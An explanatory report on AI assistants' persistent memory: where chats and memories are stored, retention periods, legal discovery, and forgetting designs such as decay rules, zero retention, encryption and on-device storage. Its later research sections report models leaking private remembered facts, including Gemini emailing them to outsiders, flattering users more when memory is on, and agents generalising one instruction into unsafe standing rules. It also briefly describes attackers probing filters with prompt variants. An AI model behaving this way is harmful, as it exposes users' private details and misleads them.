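# Should AI assistants with long-term memory be designed to forget?

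## What does an assistant with long-term memory store, and where?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Early assistants kept nothing from one conversation to the next. The leading assistants, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, now have persistent memory, which means they store information about a user and use it in later conversations. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes a typical memory as a single inference about the user, which the system writes down in plain language and reads again when a later request comes in.

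An assistant's memory spares people from repeating themselves, but it also creates a record, much of which police, opponents in a lawsuit and the provider itself can access. One of the two main proposals for protecting users is to build assistants that forget, so that there is nothing to hand over. The other is a legal privilege, under which the record would still exist but nobody could compel its disclosure or use it in court. How well either would work depends on where the information is stored, which is usually in several places.

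### Where one sentence goes

Suppose someone with a personal account asks an assistant for help with sleep and types: "I have had panic attacks since the accident."

The sentence travels to the provider's servers and enters the context window, the text a model processes when it composes an answer. The window also holds the rest of the conversation and anything the system has retrieved from memory. It is temporary, and each new conversation gets a new one. Even so, the provider's machines have handled the sentence in readable form, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's must to answer a question. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* contrasts this with Signal, a messaging app whose encryption prevents even Signal from reading users' messages.

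Next, the system may save the sentence, or an inference from it, to persistent memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older version that keeps a list of separate items, called saved memories, and a newer one that continually updates a broader summary of the user. Either can include sensitive details the user has shared. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that Gemini may also use sensitive information from past chats when its memory feature is on. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of memory unless the user switches them on, and it never saves criminal history, immigration status or financial account numbers, even on request. The panic attacks could therefore enter memory in ChatGPT or Gemini without any special setting, but in Claude only if the user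 opted in.

Users can read, correct and delete what these memory pages show, but the pages may not show everything. ChatGPT's summary can omit details that the system still uses. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but doesn't erase the source.

The conversation stays in the chat history, which is separate from memory, though the assistant can consult both. Claude's rule about health topics covers only memory, so on a paid plan, a search of past chats could still turn up the sentence in the original conversation. The separation also complicates deletion, because in both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory remains when the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove every mention of the panic attacks, a ChatGPT user has to delete the saved memory and the chat, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps.

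The provider log is the company's own record of prompts, answers and account data. The user cannot browse it and can trigger its deletion only by deleting a chat. The table gives the standard retention periods for personal accounts in late 2026. They come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the Gemini notice, with two exceptions. The figure for Claude's incognito chats is from The Washington Post, and the deletion time for Gemini is the general one Google gives for its services.

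| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat the user leaves alone | Stays until the user deletes it | Stays in the account; the user can delete it at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Chat the user deletes | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days | Gone in about two months |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
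| Chat that a safety system flags or a human reviewer reads | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years |

The last row matters most to someone who believes a chat is gone. Automated systems scan conversations for signs of violence, self-harm or other breaches of the rules, and flagged chats are stored longer even if the flag is a mistake. Google also has human reviewers read a subset of chats to improve its services. It disconnects those chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, so deleting the account's activity does not delete them. Disconnecting a chat is weaker than making it anonymous, because a message that mentions an accident may also mention the date, the road and the other driver.

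Backups can delay full deletion. Google says data can remain in encrypted backups for up to six months, and OpenAI's backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days. Users have no direct control over either company's backups.

Training is harder to reverse. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. If a user has allowed training, Anthropic may keep de-identified data in its training pipeline for up to five years. Anthropic says that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from a training run already under way or a model already trained.

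Some copies are stored outside the assistant. If the user has the assistant email a doctor about the panic attacks, the email account now holds the sentence too, under its own retention rules. The assistant can also keep data from other apps. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, material that ChatGPT reads from a connected app stays in the chat even after the user disconnects the app.

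The last place is the user's own phone or computer. Much of what appears there comes from the provider's servers. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, for example, files that a user uploads through ChatGPT's Mac app are stored in the cloud. But anyone holding an unlocked phone with the app signed in can read the history, and screenshots or browser records may outlast the chat.

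On a work account, the employer can also read some of what is stored. Under Anthropic's business plans, an employer cannot open or edit an individual's memories but can export the staff's chats, including incognito ones. Some business customers arrange zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after processing them. The Washington Post notes that consumers cannot get this from OpenAI or Anthropic.

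Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of storage for conversations with the company's most capable models, even for business customers, whatever their earlier arrangement. The company's reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a safety flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

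### What an agent adds

An agent is an assistant that acts for the user over several steps, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, editing files or sending messages. It keeps an action log, which records details such as the tools it called, the files it changed and the messages it sent. The agent needs this log to resume an interrupted task and to avoid booking the same flight twice, and the user needs it to check the work and undo mistakes.

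Suppose the same user now asks an agent to find a nearby therapist who treats panic attacks and to book the first free appointment. The agent's action log may show which clinics it looked at, what it typed into the booking form, the therapist's name, and the time of the visit. The user wrote almost none of this log, but it is a fuller account of their health than the chat, in which they disclosed a symptom.

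Google's notice describes such records in some detail. Gemini can carry out tasks in a remote browser and on a remote computer, both run by Google. Google collects screen captures and other page content, information about the steps taken, and the cookies that keep the user signed in to websites. The remote computer stores code and files related to the task, which can include sensitive material from connected apps. Users can clear all this in the task settings, but deleting their ordinary Gemini activity does not clear it. Neither action deletes the clinic's own record of the booking.

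Chat memory and agent memory are also merging. In August 2026, Anthropic gave Claude and its work agent, Cowork, a shared memory (*Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). Cowork can now use a detail from a chat in a task weeks later, and chats can use what comes up during the task. Cowork sessions that run locally on the user's computer do not use this memory.

### The legal terms

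Suppose the user sues the driver who caused the accident and claims compensation for psychological harm. The driver's lawyers would want to know whether the panic attacks began after the crash. The lawsuit enters discovery, the stage in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other and from outsiders. The driver's lawyers can ask the user directly for any conversations with an assistant that bear on the claim.

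Private litigants normally use a subpoena to get evidence from someone outside the lawsuit, such as the user's employer. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and it usually doesn't require a judge to first find probable cause, which is roughly good reason to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. Police and prosecutors use subpoenas too, but they generally need a warrant to carry out a search. A warrant is a judge's authorisation, based on probable cause and limited to the things it describes. Federal law restricts which of these can be used to get the content of conversations from a provider, and the restrictions differ for police and private litigants.

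Once a lawsuit is under way or reasonably expected, the people involved must keep relevant evidence (a preservation duty). From then on, the user who deletes the chat about panic attacks may be destroying evidence, even though the delete button still works.

A privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person refuse to disclose certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer, and keep others from disclosing them. If the user had described the panic attacks to a psychotherapist, a privilege would probably cover the conversation, though suing over psychological harm can put that protection at risk. There is no settled privilege for what a user tells an assistant.

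A court can also order a provider to preserve data even after users delete it. In 2025, while The New York Times and other plaintiffs were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, a judge ordered the company to keep consumer chats it would otherwise have erased, including those users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but that the company still held some user data from April to September of that year, accessible only to a small legal and security team. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their data.

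### How often chats reach a court

The Washington Post reviewed public records and local news and found a dozen instances over two years in which court cases cited chatbot transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from users' devices, after a police search or a demand from the other side in a civil case. A Missouri man let an officer search his phone without a warrant. In Michigan, a defence lawyer volunteered his client's devices for a search to show openness. In a handful of instances, the AI company had reported disturbing content to the police.

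A dozen is very few for a technology with hundreds of millions of users, but it is surely an undercount, because most evidence exchanged in civil discovery never enters a public file and many cases settle before trial. This kind of exposure does happen, but we can't estimate from this count how likely it is for an individual user.

Prosecutors in Florida charged a man with murdering two graduate students, one of them his roommate. Their affidavit quotes questions he allegedly asked ChatGPT days before the students disappeared, about what would happen to a person left in a dumpster and how anyone would find out (Levenson, *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, CNN, 2026). Few people would want a rule that kept such messages from investigators.

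Bradley Heppner, the former chair of a bankrupt financial company, pleaded not guilty to securities and wire fraud and used Claude to prepare reports about his defence. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court*, his attorney argued that the material should be withheld from prosecutors because it contained details from his lawyers. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* recounts that Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed because Claude is not an attorney and Heppner had not shown that the exchanges were confidential. More than a dozen large American law firms have since advised clients on how to keep their chats from being used in court.

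### The two proposals

A forgetting design is any technical choice that prevents information from being stored, makes it expire, or makes it unreadable to the provider. Its main attraction, as the 2025 order shows, is that a court cannot make a company preserve or produce information it never had. It also protects against hackers and curious employees. But it doesn't affect the email already sent to the doctor or a screenshot on the phone, and the user loses the record along with everyone else.

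The alternative is a privilege for conversations with an assistant. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for one under the name "AI privilege", according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The assistant could then keep remembering the panic attacks, and the driver's lawyers could not demand the conversation from the user or the provider. A privilege could in principle also cover the copy on the phone, which deletion by the provider may miss. But it is a rule about evidence, so it would not prevent a data breach or stop the provider's own reviewers from reading the chat.

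## How can an assistant be built to forget?

People say that an assistant "forgets" in three situations. The assistant may stop recalling a fact, so that the fact no longer affects its answers. The provider may erase its copies, or it may never have been able to read the information. A user who mentioned panic attacks can't tell these situations apart, because in each one the next conversation goes ahead as if the subject had never come up. The difference matters if an investigator gets a warrant, because a provider whose assistant has merely stopped recalling the panic attacks still has the text and can hand it over.

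### Expiry dates and decay scores

The simplest design gives each memory an expiry date, after which the software removes it. Researchers who build memory for agents often use more flexible methods. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) groups these by what they measure: how old a memory is, how often the system retrieves it, or how important it seems. Some systems combine these measures into one score that falls with time and rises with use.

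*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) describes one such system. Its rule comes from the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a psychologist who measured how quickly people forget:

R = exp(−t/S)

Here R is retention, t is time, and S is the memory's strength, in the same units as t. R begins at 1 and has dropped to about 0.37 by the time t equals S, so a stronger memory fades more slowly. Strength is a weighted sum, with a set minimum:

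S = α log(1 + a) + βi + γc + δe

In this formula, a is the number of times the system has accessed the memory, i is its importance, c is the number of times something has confirmed it, and e is its emotional salience. The Greek letters are the weights. Because of the logarithm, the first few recalls strengthen a memory much more than later ones do.

Suppose the system saves the panic attacks as a memory with S = 5 days and removes any memory whose R falls below 0.2. R = exp(−t/5) reaches 0.2 at t = 5 × ln 5, so the memory lasts about 8 days. If the user asks about sleep again on day 6, the system retrieves the memory, resets t to zero and raises S to 10. The memory then lasts another 10 × ln 5, or about 16 days.

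The provider's log has its own retention period. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The dates below assume a 30-day log.

| | Memory never recalled (S = 5) | Memory recalled on day 6 (S rises to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops recalling it | About day 8 | About day 22 |
| The provider erases the log | About day 38 | About day 52 |

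In the first case, the assistant would behave from day 8 as if it had never heard of the panic attacks, but the police could still demand the text until about day 38. In a real product, they could demand it for much longer, because the original chat normally stays in the user's history.

How long a memory lasts also depends on the thresholds and the shape of the curve. The system in *SuperLocalMemory* only archives a memory that falls to 0.2 and counts it as forgotten at 0.05, which takes about 15 days when S is 5. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a Weibull rule, usually written exp(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the last successful retrieval. When κ is 1, this is the same curve as before. With η at 5 days and removal below 0.2, a memory lasts about 6 days if κ is 2 and about 13 if κ is 0.5.

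Designers have built most of these systems for performance. *SuperLocalMemory* gives three reasons to forget: irrelevant memories dilute search results, storage grows, and old memories crowd out recent ones. Privacy is not among them, and the formula doesn't account for it. Emotional salience and each return to the subject raise S, so the system would probably remember the panic attacks longer than the user's preference for short answers. A designer who cared about privacy would want sensitive memories to fade faster, or would set an expiry date that use cannot extend. Some work does treat privacy as a goal. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* cites a benchmark, FiFA, on which policies that cap memory size reduced computation and helped preserve privacy.

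Removing a memory can leave traces of it elsewhere in the system. *FadeMem* (2026) reports a design that reduces storage by 45%, partly by fusing related memories. If that system had merged "panic attacks since the accident" with "sleeps badly", deleting the original memory could leave the merged version behind. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) stores memories as a graph, with facts as points and relationships as links, and removes obsolete points and links while keeping the overall structure. A remaining link between the user and a clinic could still reveal a lot about the user. Many systems also store an embedding of each memory, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and is used for search. The embedding has to be deleted along with the text.

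An outsider can test this kind of forgetting by asking the assistant about the subject, but the text may still be stored even if the assistant doesn't mention it. To confirm that the text is gone, someone has to look in the database, which people can do if they run the memory system on their own computers but not if they use a hosted assistant.

### Deletion and temporary chats

The 30-day limit on deleted chats in ChatGPT and Claude has exceptions beyond flagged chats. OpenAI does not promise to delete a chat it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and deleting a chat does not delete a file the user saved separately. If the user clicked the thumbs-up button on an answer, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years.

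Providers can choose whether deleting a chat also deletes the memories drawn from it, and Anthropic has tried both designs. Claude's older memory system, which some Enterprise customers still have, rewrites a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, so a deleted chat's contribution disappears within a day. The current version saves separate entries during a conversation so that the next one can use them immediately, but those entries remain when the user deletes the chat. A provider could make memories available immediately and still delete them with the chat by recording which chat each memory came from.

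Information from a chat is hardest to remove from a model's trained weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Training on a chat changes many of those numbers slightly, so there is no single record to find and erase. Researchers in a field called machine unlearning are working on ways to remove specific information from a trained model. For now, keeping the chat out of training is more dependable.

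An assistant can offer temporary chats. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, these create no memories, do not appear in the history and are not used for training. Before starting one, the user chooses whether it may draw on existing memories. If the user later saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat. OpenAI keeps a safety copy for 30 days, so for legal purposes a temporary chat is still a stored chat, but one kept only for a short time.

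Users cannot confirm any of this themselves. An auditor could plant a test message, delete it, and look for it in the provider's databases and backups a month later. Finding no copy would show that the process worked for that message at that time, but it would not rule out a later court order like the one OpenAI received in 2025.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider's computers hold the prompt in working memory while the model generates an answer, and save neither the prompt nor the answer to permanent storage. Some data stays in working memory longer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the company briefly caches intermediate calculations so that a repeated prompt runs faster, and that one feature holds an encrypted conversation in memory for up to an hour after its last use.

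Anthropic's zero data retention arrangement for business customers covers specific services and excludes many useful features because they have to store data. The table shows what Anthropic may still hold for a customer with this arrangement.

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Requests submitted in bulk for later processing | 29 days |
| Data from running code on Anthropic's servers | Up to 30 days |
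| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they reach a set expiry date |
| Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Conversations that safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |

Anthropic does not block these features for customers with zero data retention, so a programmer who switches on code execution may not realise that the arrangement doesn't cover that data.

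An assistant can have persistent memory under zero data retention if somebody other than the model provider stores the memory. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, keeps its files on the customer's own systems. The customer is usually a company that has built an app on Claude, and that company may keep everything. Someone who discusses panic attacks with a wellness app gains little privacy from Anthropic's zero retention if the app maker keeps a record of the conversation.

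The newest versions of zero data retention also move the record to the customer. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, an alternative to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can unlock it. Automated systems examine related requests together and send OpenAI the type and severity of any problem, but not the text. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

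Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company had talked to more than 100 business customers, many of whom found the 30-day rule difficult to live with. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The 30-day rule is still the default for Anthropic's strongest models, including Fable 5.2, and customers need the company's express authorisation to be exempt.

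A business customer has little way to check that a provider stores nothing, because the assistant's answers look the same either way. The customer has to rely on a contract, perhaps backed by an audit. Willing suggests asking what "zero" retention covers, since a provider that discards prompts may still keep metadata, usage statistics and safety signals.

### Encryption with a key only the user holds

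Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the key never leaves the user's devices, the provider can store the user's history and memory without being able to read either. OpenAI has said its long-term plans include this kind of encryption for ChatGPT messages.

Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out that a chatbot's provider is often one end of the conversation. Encrypting messages on their way to OpenAI's servers therefore doesn't stop OpenAI from having readable text once they arrive.

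A key that only the user holds can protect conversations in storage, but not while the model is processing them. The user's device encrypts each chat before uploading it. When the user asks a new question, the device downloads and decrypts the relevant parts of the history and sends them to the model with the question. This encryption may disable features that run on the provider's servers. For instance, Anthropic's Enterprise customers who manage their own encryption keys cannot search past chats, because the content is encrypted.

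Destroying an encryption key is also a quick way to delete. If each chat has its own key, erasing that key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including copies in backups that the provider would otherwise take weeks to overwrite. It does not affect summaries or embeddings that the system made from the readable text and stored elsewhere, weights trained on the chat, or screenshots. It also fails if anyone has kept a second copy of the key, and a provider that holds the keys could be ordered to preserve them.

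Independent researchers can check part of such a design by reading the app's code and monitoring what it sends. Proving that no spare key exists is harder. Some hardware can generate a key and prevent its export, which is better evidence than a promise that no copy exists.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment deals with the moment of processing. It is isolated hardware in which data can be processed without the operator being able to read it. A request to an assistant running in one would normally go through these steps:

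1. The provider publishes the software it intends to run, along with a digital fingerprint of it.
2. The server's chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has actually loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. Engineers call this remote attestation.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. The device encrypts the message so that only the isolated environment can unlock it.
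5. The environment decrypts the message, runs the model, encrypts the answer and discards the rest.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some requests from Apple's AI features, is the best-known system that aims for this kind of privacy. Axios calls it at least a partial answer to the problem that the provider is one end of the conversation.

This is the only design here that gives the user's device technical evidence about the provider's servers before the device sends anything. That evidence, a matching software fingerprint, is useful only if people outside the company know what the software does. Tinfoil (2025), which sells private AI computing and so has an interest in the question, argued that a private ChatGPT would require OpenAI to open its infrastructure code to auditors and users.

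Users also have to trust more than the code. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse, and concludes that these designs offer weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, counts software updates among the open problems, since every update changes the fingerprint and someone has to examine each new version. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* adds that a company could later weaken its safeguards for business reasons or under government pressure.

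An environment that discards everything will have no record of the panic attacks next week, so persistent memory has to be stored on the user's device, or by the provider but encrypted with a key the provider cannot use. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that information may become readable to the provider again when it leaves the environment for memory, account history, outside tools or human safety review. An agent that books a therapist also has to tell the clinic who the patient is.

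### On-device storage

The remaining option is to keep the data on the user's own phone or computer. A small model can run there too, so that conversations never have to leave the device. The strongest models are too large for that, so the device would have to send the relevant memories to the provider with each request. The provider would then log those memories unless it also used zero data retention or a trusted execution environment.

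An assistant that runs locally may still send its records elsewhere. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives businesses access to records of their staff's activity, can include transcripts of agent sessions run on employees' own machines. These transcripts are kept for six years by default, but the API does not capture local sessions covered by zero data retention. An outsider can test a claim of local storage by monitoring what the device uploads, although encryption may hide the contents.

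### Google's Location History

Google's Location History is the best evidence that a storage design can end a whole class of legal demands. Once switched on, the service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. It could place the phone within 20 metres and work out which floor of a building it was on. More than 500 million people had enabled it, and Google kept all their records in one repository on its own servers.

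The repository let police search for people they could not name. With a geofence warrant, they drew a boundary around a crime scene and required Google to say whose phones had been inside it. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). By 2021, they made up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

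The *Chatrie* case shows how a geofence warrant worked. On 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras didn't identify him, but he had appeared to be talking on a phone. Police obtained a warrant for Google's location data on phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been there within half an hour of the robbery. Police narrowed the list to nine and received two hours of movements for each, then narrowed it to three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

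Google tried to limit these searches while it still held the data. In June 2020 it announced that it would delete Location History after 18 months by default. From 2022 it objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants on constitutional grounds, and in over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied. One warrant that it defeated in court had covered more than 1,000 people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico.

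Even the 30-day limit that AI companies commonly apply to deleted chats would not have erased the record in time to help Chatrie, because the police applied for their warrant 25 days after the robbery.

In December 2023, Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* announced that these records, now called Timeline, would move to users' devices. The default period before automatic deletion would fall from 18 months to three, and optional cloud backups would be encrypted so that even Google could not read them. By July 2025, Google had either deleted the data on its servers or moved it to users' devices. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court in its *Chatrie* brief that it could no longer respond to geofence warrants for Location History. The Court noted this in a footnote to its opinion, which held that the police had carried out a search when they obtained Chatrie's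 data.

The Court relied on Google's own account, which no outsider can confirm by searching all of Google's servers, but other evidence is consistent with it. *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* (Crocker, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also describes mass geofence searches of Google users as impossible since July 2025. Forensic software companies have had to adapt too, because investigators who could once export Timeline data through a desktop browser now have to get it from a mobile device (Forensic Focus, *GMDSOFT Tech Letter Vol 10*).

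The move made data easier to lose. Google accidentally erased years of some users' travel records, according to PhoneArena's *Google accidentally erases many users' Timeline data wiping out years of travel*. Backups are off by default, and Android users must turn off automatic deletion before they can enable them. Those users therefore have to choose between protecting their records against a lost phone and having them expire automatically.

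Location History was also an easier case than an assistant. A phone can draw a map of its owner's past trips without Google's servers, but most assistants still need a server to process the question. Moving the memory to the phone would remove the central store that police could search, but the provider log would remain.

### What police can still get

Timeline data is still on the phone, and on every other device where the user is signed in and has Timeline running. If police have a suspect, they can seek a warrant for the phone or ask its owner for consent. Forensic tools can then process Timeline data from Android phones and iPhones. Police will find about three months of it unless the user has changed the default.

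Other location traces on the phone may be harder to interpret. *Inside the black box* (2026), a forensic study of how Android calculates location, argues that investigators need to know how the system produced a trace before they can judge its reliability.

Police can no longer use Google's Location History to identify an unknown suspect, which was most of the value of a geofence warrant. They have few direct substitutes. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, but Google was the only company known to respond to them. Apple reported receiving 26 in 2023.

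Investigators have turned to other sources. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* describes court orders for every phone that connected to a particular cell tower, federal agencies that buy location data from the advertising industry without a warrant, and demands for everyone who searched for a certain phrase. It also lists searches of the prompts people type into AI chatbots.

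## What do users gain and lose when an assistant forgets?

What an assistant remembers affects its users even if, like most, they never face a warrant or a lawsuit over their chats. It changes the answers they get and the messages the assistant writes for them, and it adds to what a thief or a relative could find in their account.

The argument for computers that forget is older than AI assistants. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of internet law, made it in his 2009 book *Delete*. He argued that for most of history people forgot by default, because recording and finding information took effort. Cheap storage and search engines reversed this. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist who was refused entry to the US in 2006 after a border guard searched for his name online and found an article in which Feldmar mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. Mayer-Schönberger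 worried that a perfect record ties people to who they used to be. He proposed that people set an expiry date whenever they save information.

Unlike Feldmar's article, an assistant's memory is normally private, but it can still hold users to their past. Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that notices its user goes to the pub after long days of meetings and starts reserving a table whenever the calendar is full. If the user is trying to drink less, those reservations make it harder.

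### Facts in the wrong place

Suppose the user with panic attacks asks an assistant to write to their landlord about a broken heater. The landlord doesn't need to know about the panic attacks, though a doctor might. Whether it is appropriate to share a fact depends on the setting, a principle privacy researchers call contextual integrity.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep sensitive remembered facts out of messages where they don't belong. They invented ten people with an average of 147 remembered facts each, and had eight models write messages for them to recipients such as loan officers and doctors. A model's violation score is the share of sensitive facts that it revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, over five attempts at every task. This measure is demanding because a single lapse counts. If a model has a 5% chance of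 mentioning a user's panic attacks each time it drafts a letter to their landlord, the chance that at least one of five drafts mentions them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

GPT-4o had the lowest violation score, 15%, but it included only 44% of the facts the tasks required. The newer GPT-5 included 57% of them and had a violation score of 25%. The violation scores for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-3 32B were 44% and 69%. Leaks also built up with use. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Telling models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing. One weakness of the test is that GPT-5, one of the models tested, labeled what was private, although the researchers kept only the clearest cases.

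In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including some newer ones. They measured how often a model brought up facts from an unrelated part of the user's life, how often it deferred to the user's stored beliefs when the question called for an objective answer, and how often it failed to fully use a helpful memory. The table shows failure rates for five of the models.

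| Model | Brings up unrelated facts | Defers to stored beliefs | Fails to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 84% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o on all three measures, so newer models can improve. But Gemini 3 Pro, which made good use of helpful memories, did badly on the other two. The first two columns overstate how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that make models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong.

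Screening each memory for sensitive content would miss some leaks, because facts that are harmless alone can reveal a secret together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme. An assistant that has all three facts could mention the counselling while writing a packing list. In 288 invented cases of this kind, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, stated the full secret in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system. It did so in 23% of cases with the complete conversation history and in none with no history.

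A user who reads a draft can catch private details that the assistant has added from memory, but not if an agent sends the message unread. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, got Gemini to send emails disclosing facts from memory that were not in the conversations behind the emails. Of 83 personal details, 59 reached an outside recipient at least once. These included a home address, immigration status and heavy drinking. The researchers set out to show that such leaks were possible, so the test doesn't measure how common they are.

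### Stale and mistaken memories

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories donated by 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. About 84% were based directly on what the user had said. For 35% of the users, the memories included health information.

An accurate memory can become misleading. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied donated ChatGPT records from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found passing symptoms recorded as lasting conditions, such as a "persistent dry cough". An assistant that still treats its user as ill a year later may give worse advice than one with no record of the illness.

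Outdated memories can be updated instead of forgotten. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that ChatGPT's original saved memories tend to go stale. In its example, a user who has returned from Singapore asks for takeaway food, and ChatGPT suggests restaurants there. The system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 revises memories as time passes, so a planned trip becomes a past one. This works well for events with dates, but a user who recovers from a cough may never tell the assistant, so the memory of the cough may remain out of date.

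Agents can also turn an instruction for one task into a general rule. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), researchers told GPT-5.6 to prioritise speed on one task and let it write a note for later. In four comparisons on later tasks, the note raised the rate of unsafe actions by 12 to 22 percentage points, in one case from 7% to 29%. When the agent had the full transcript of the earlier session instead of its note, the rate stayed close to the rate with no memory. The problem therefore came from the agent's note, which left out the limits of the original instruction. Of the notes about permissions, 69% to 94% of those written by the Claude models in the study stated a standing rule, compared with 15% of GPT-5.6's.

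### Flattery

When a model has information about its user's beliefs, it may give answers the user wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without the students' data, and checked whether the answers pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

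A short memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. For these three models, the profile had a larger effect than the full conversations. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profile, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

GPT 5.1's result suggests that better training can prevent some of this flattery without any forgetting. But in PersistBench, even GPT-5.2, which deferred to stored beliefs least often, failed on 59% of the samples that tested for this. Switching memory off reduced the failures substantially.

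### Breaches and shared accounts

An assistant that forgets leaves less for a thief who breaks into a user's account. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 memories from 766 users and found mainly preferences and details about work, but some contained medical information, login credentials or personal data about other people. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of nearly 2,000 American adults, a third of AI users said they told chatbots things they kept from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy tools, so it has an interest in that result.

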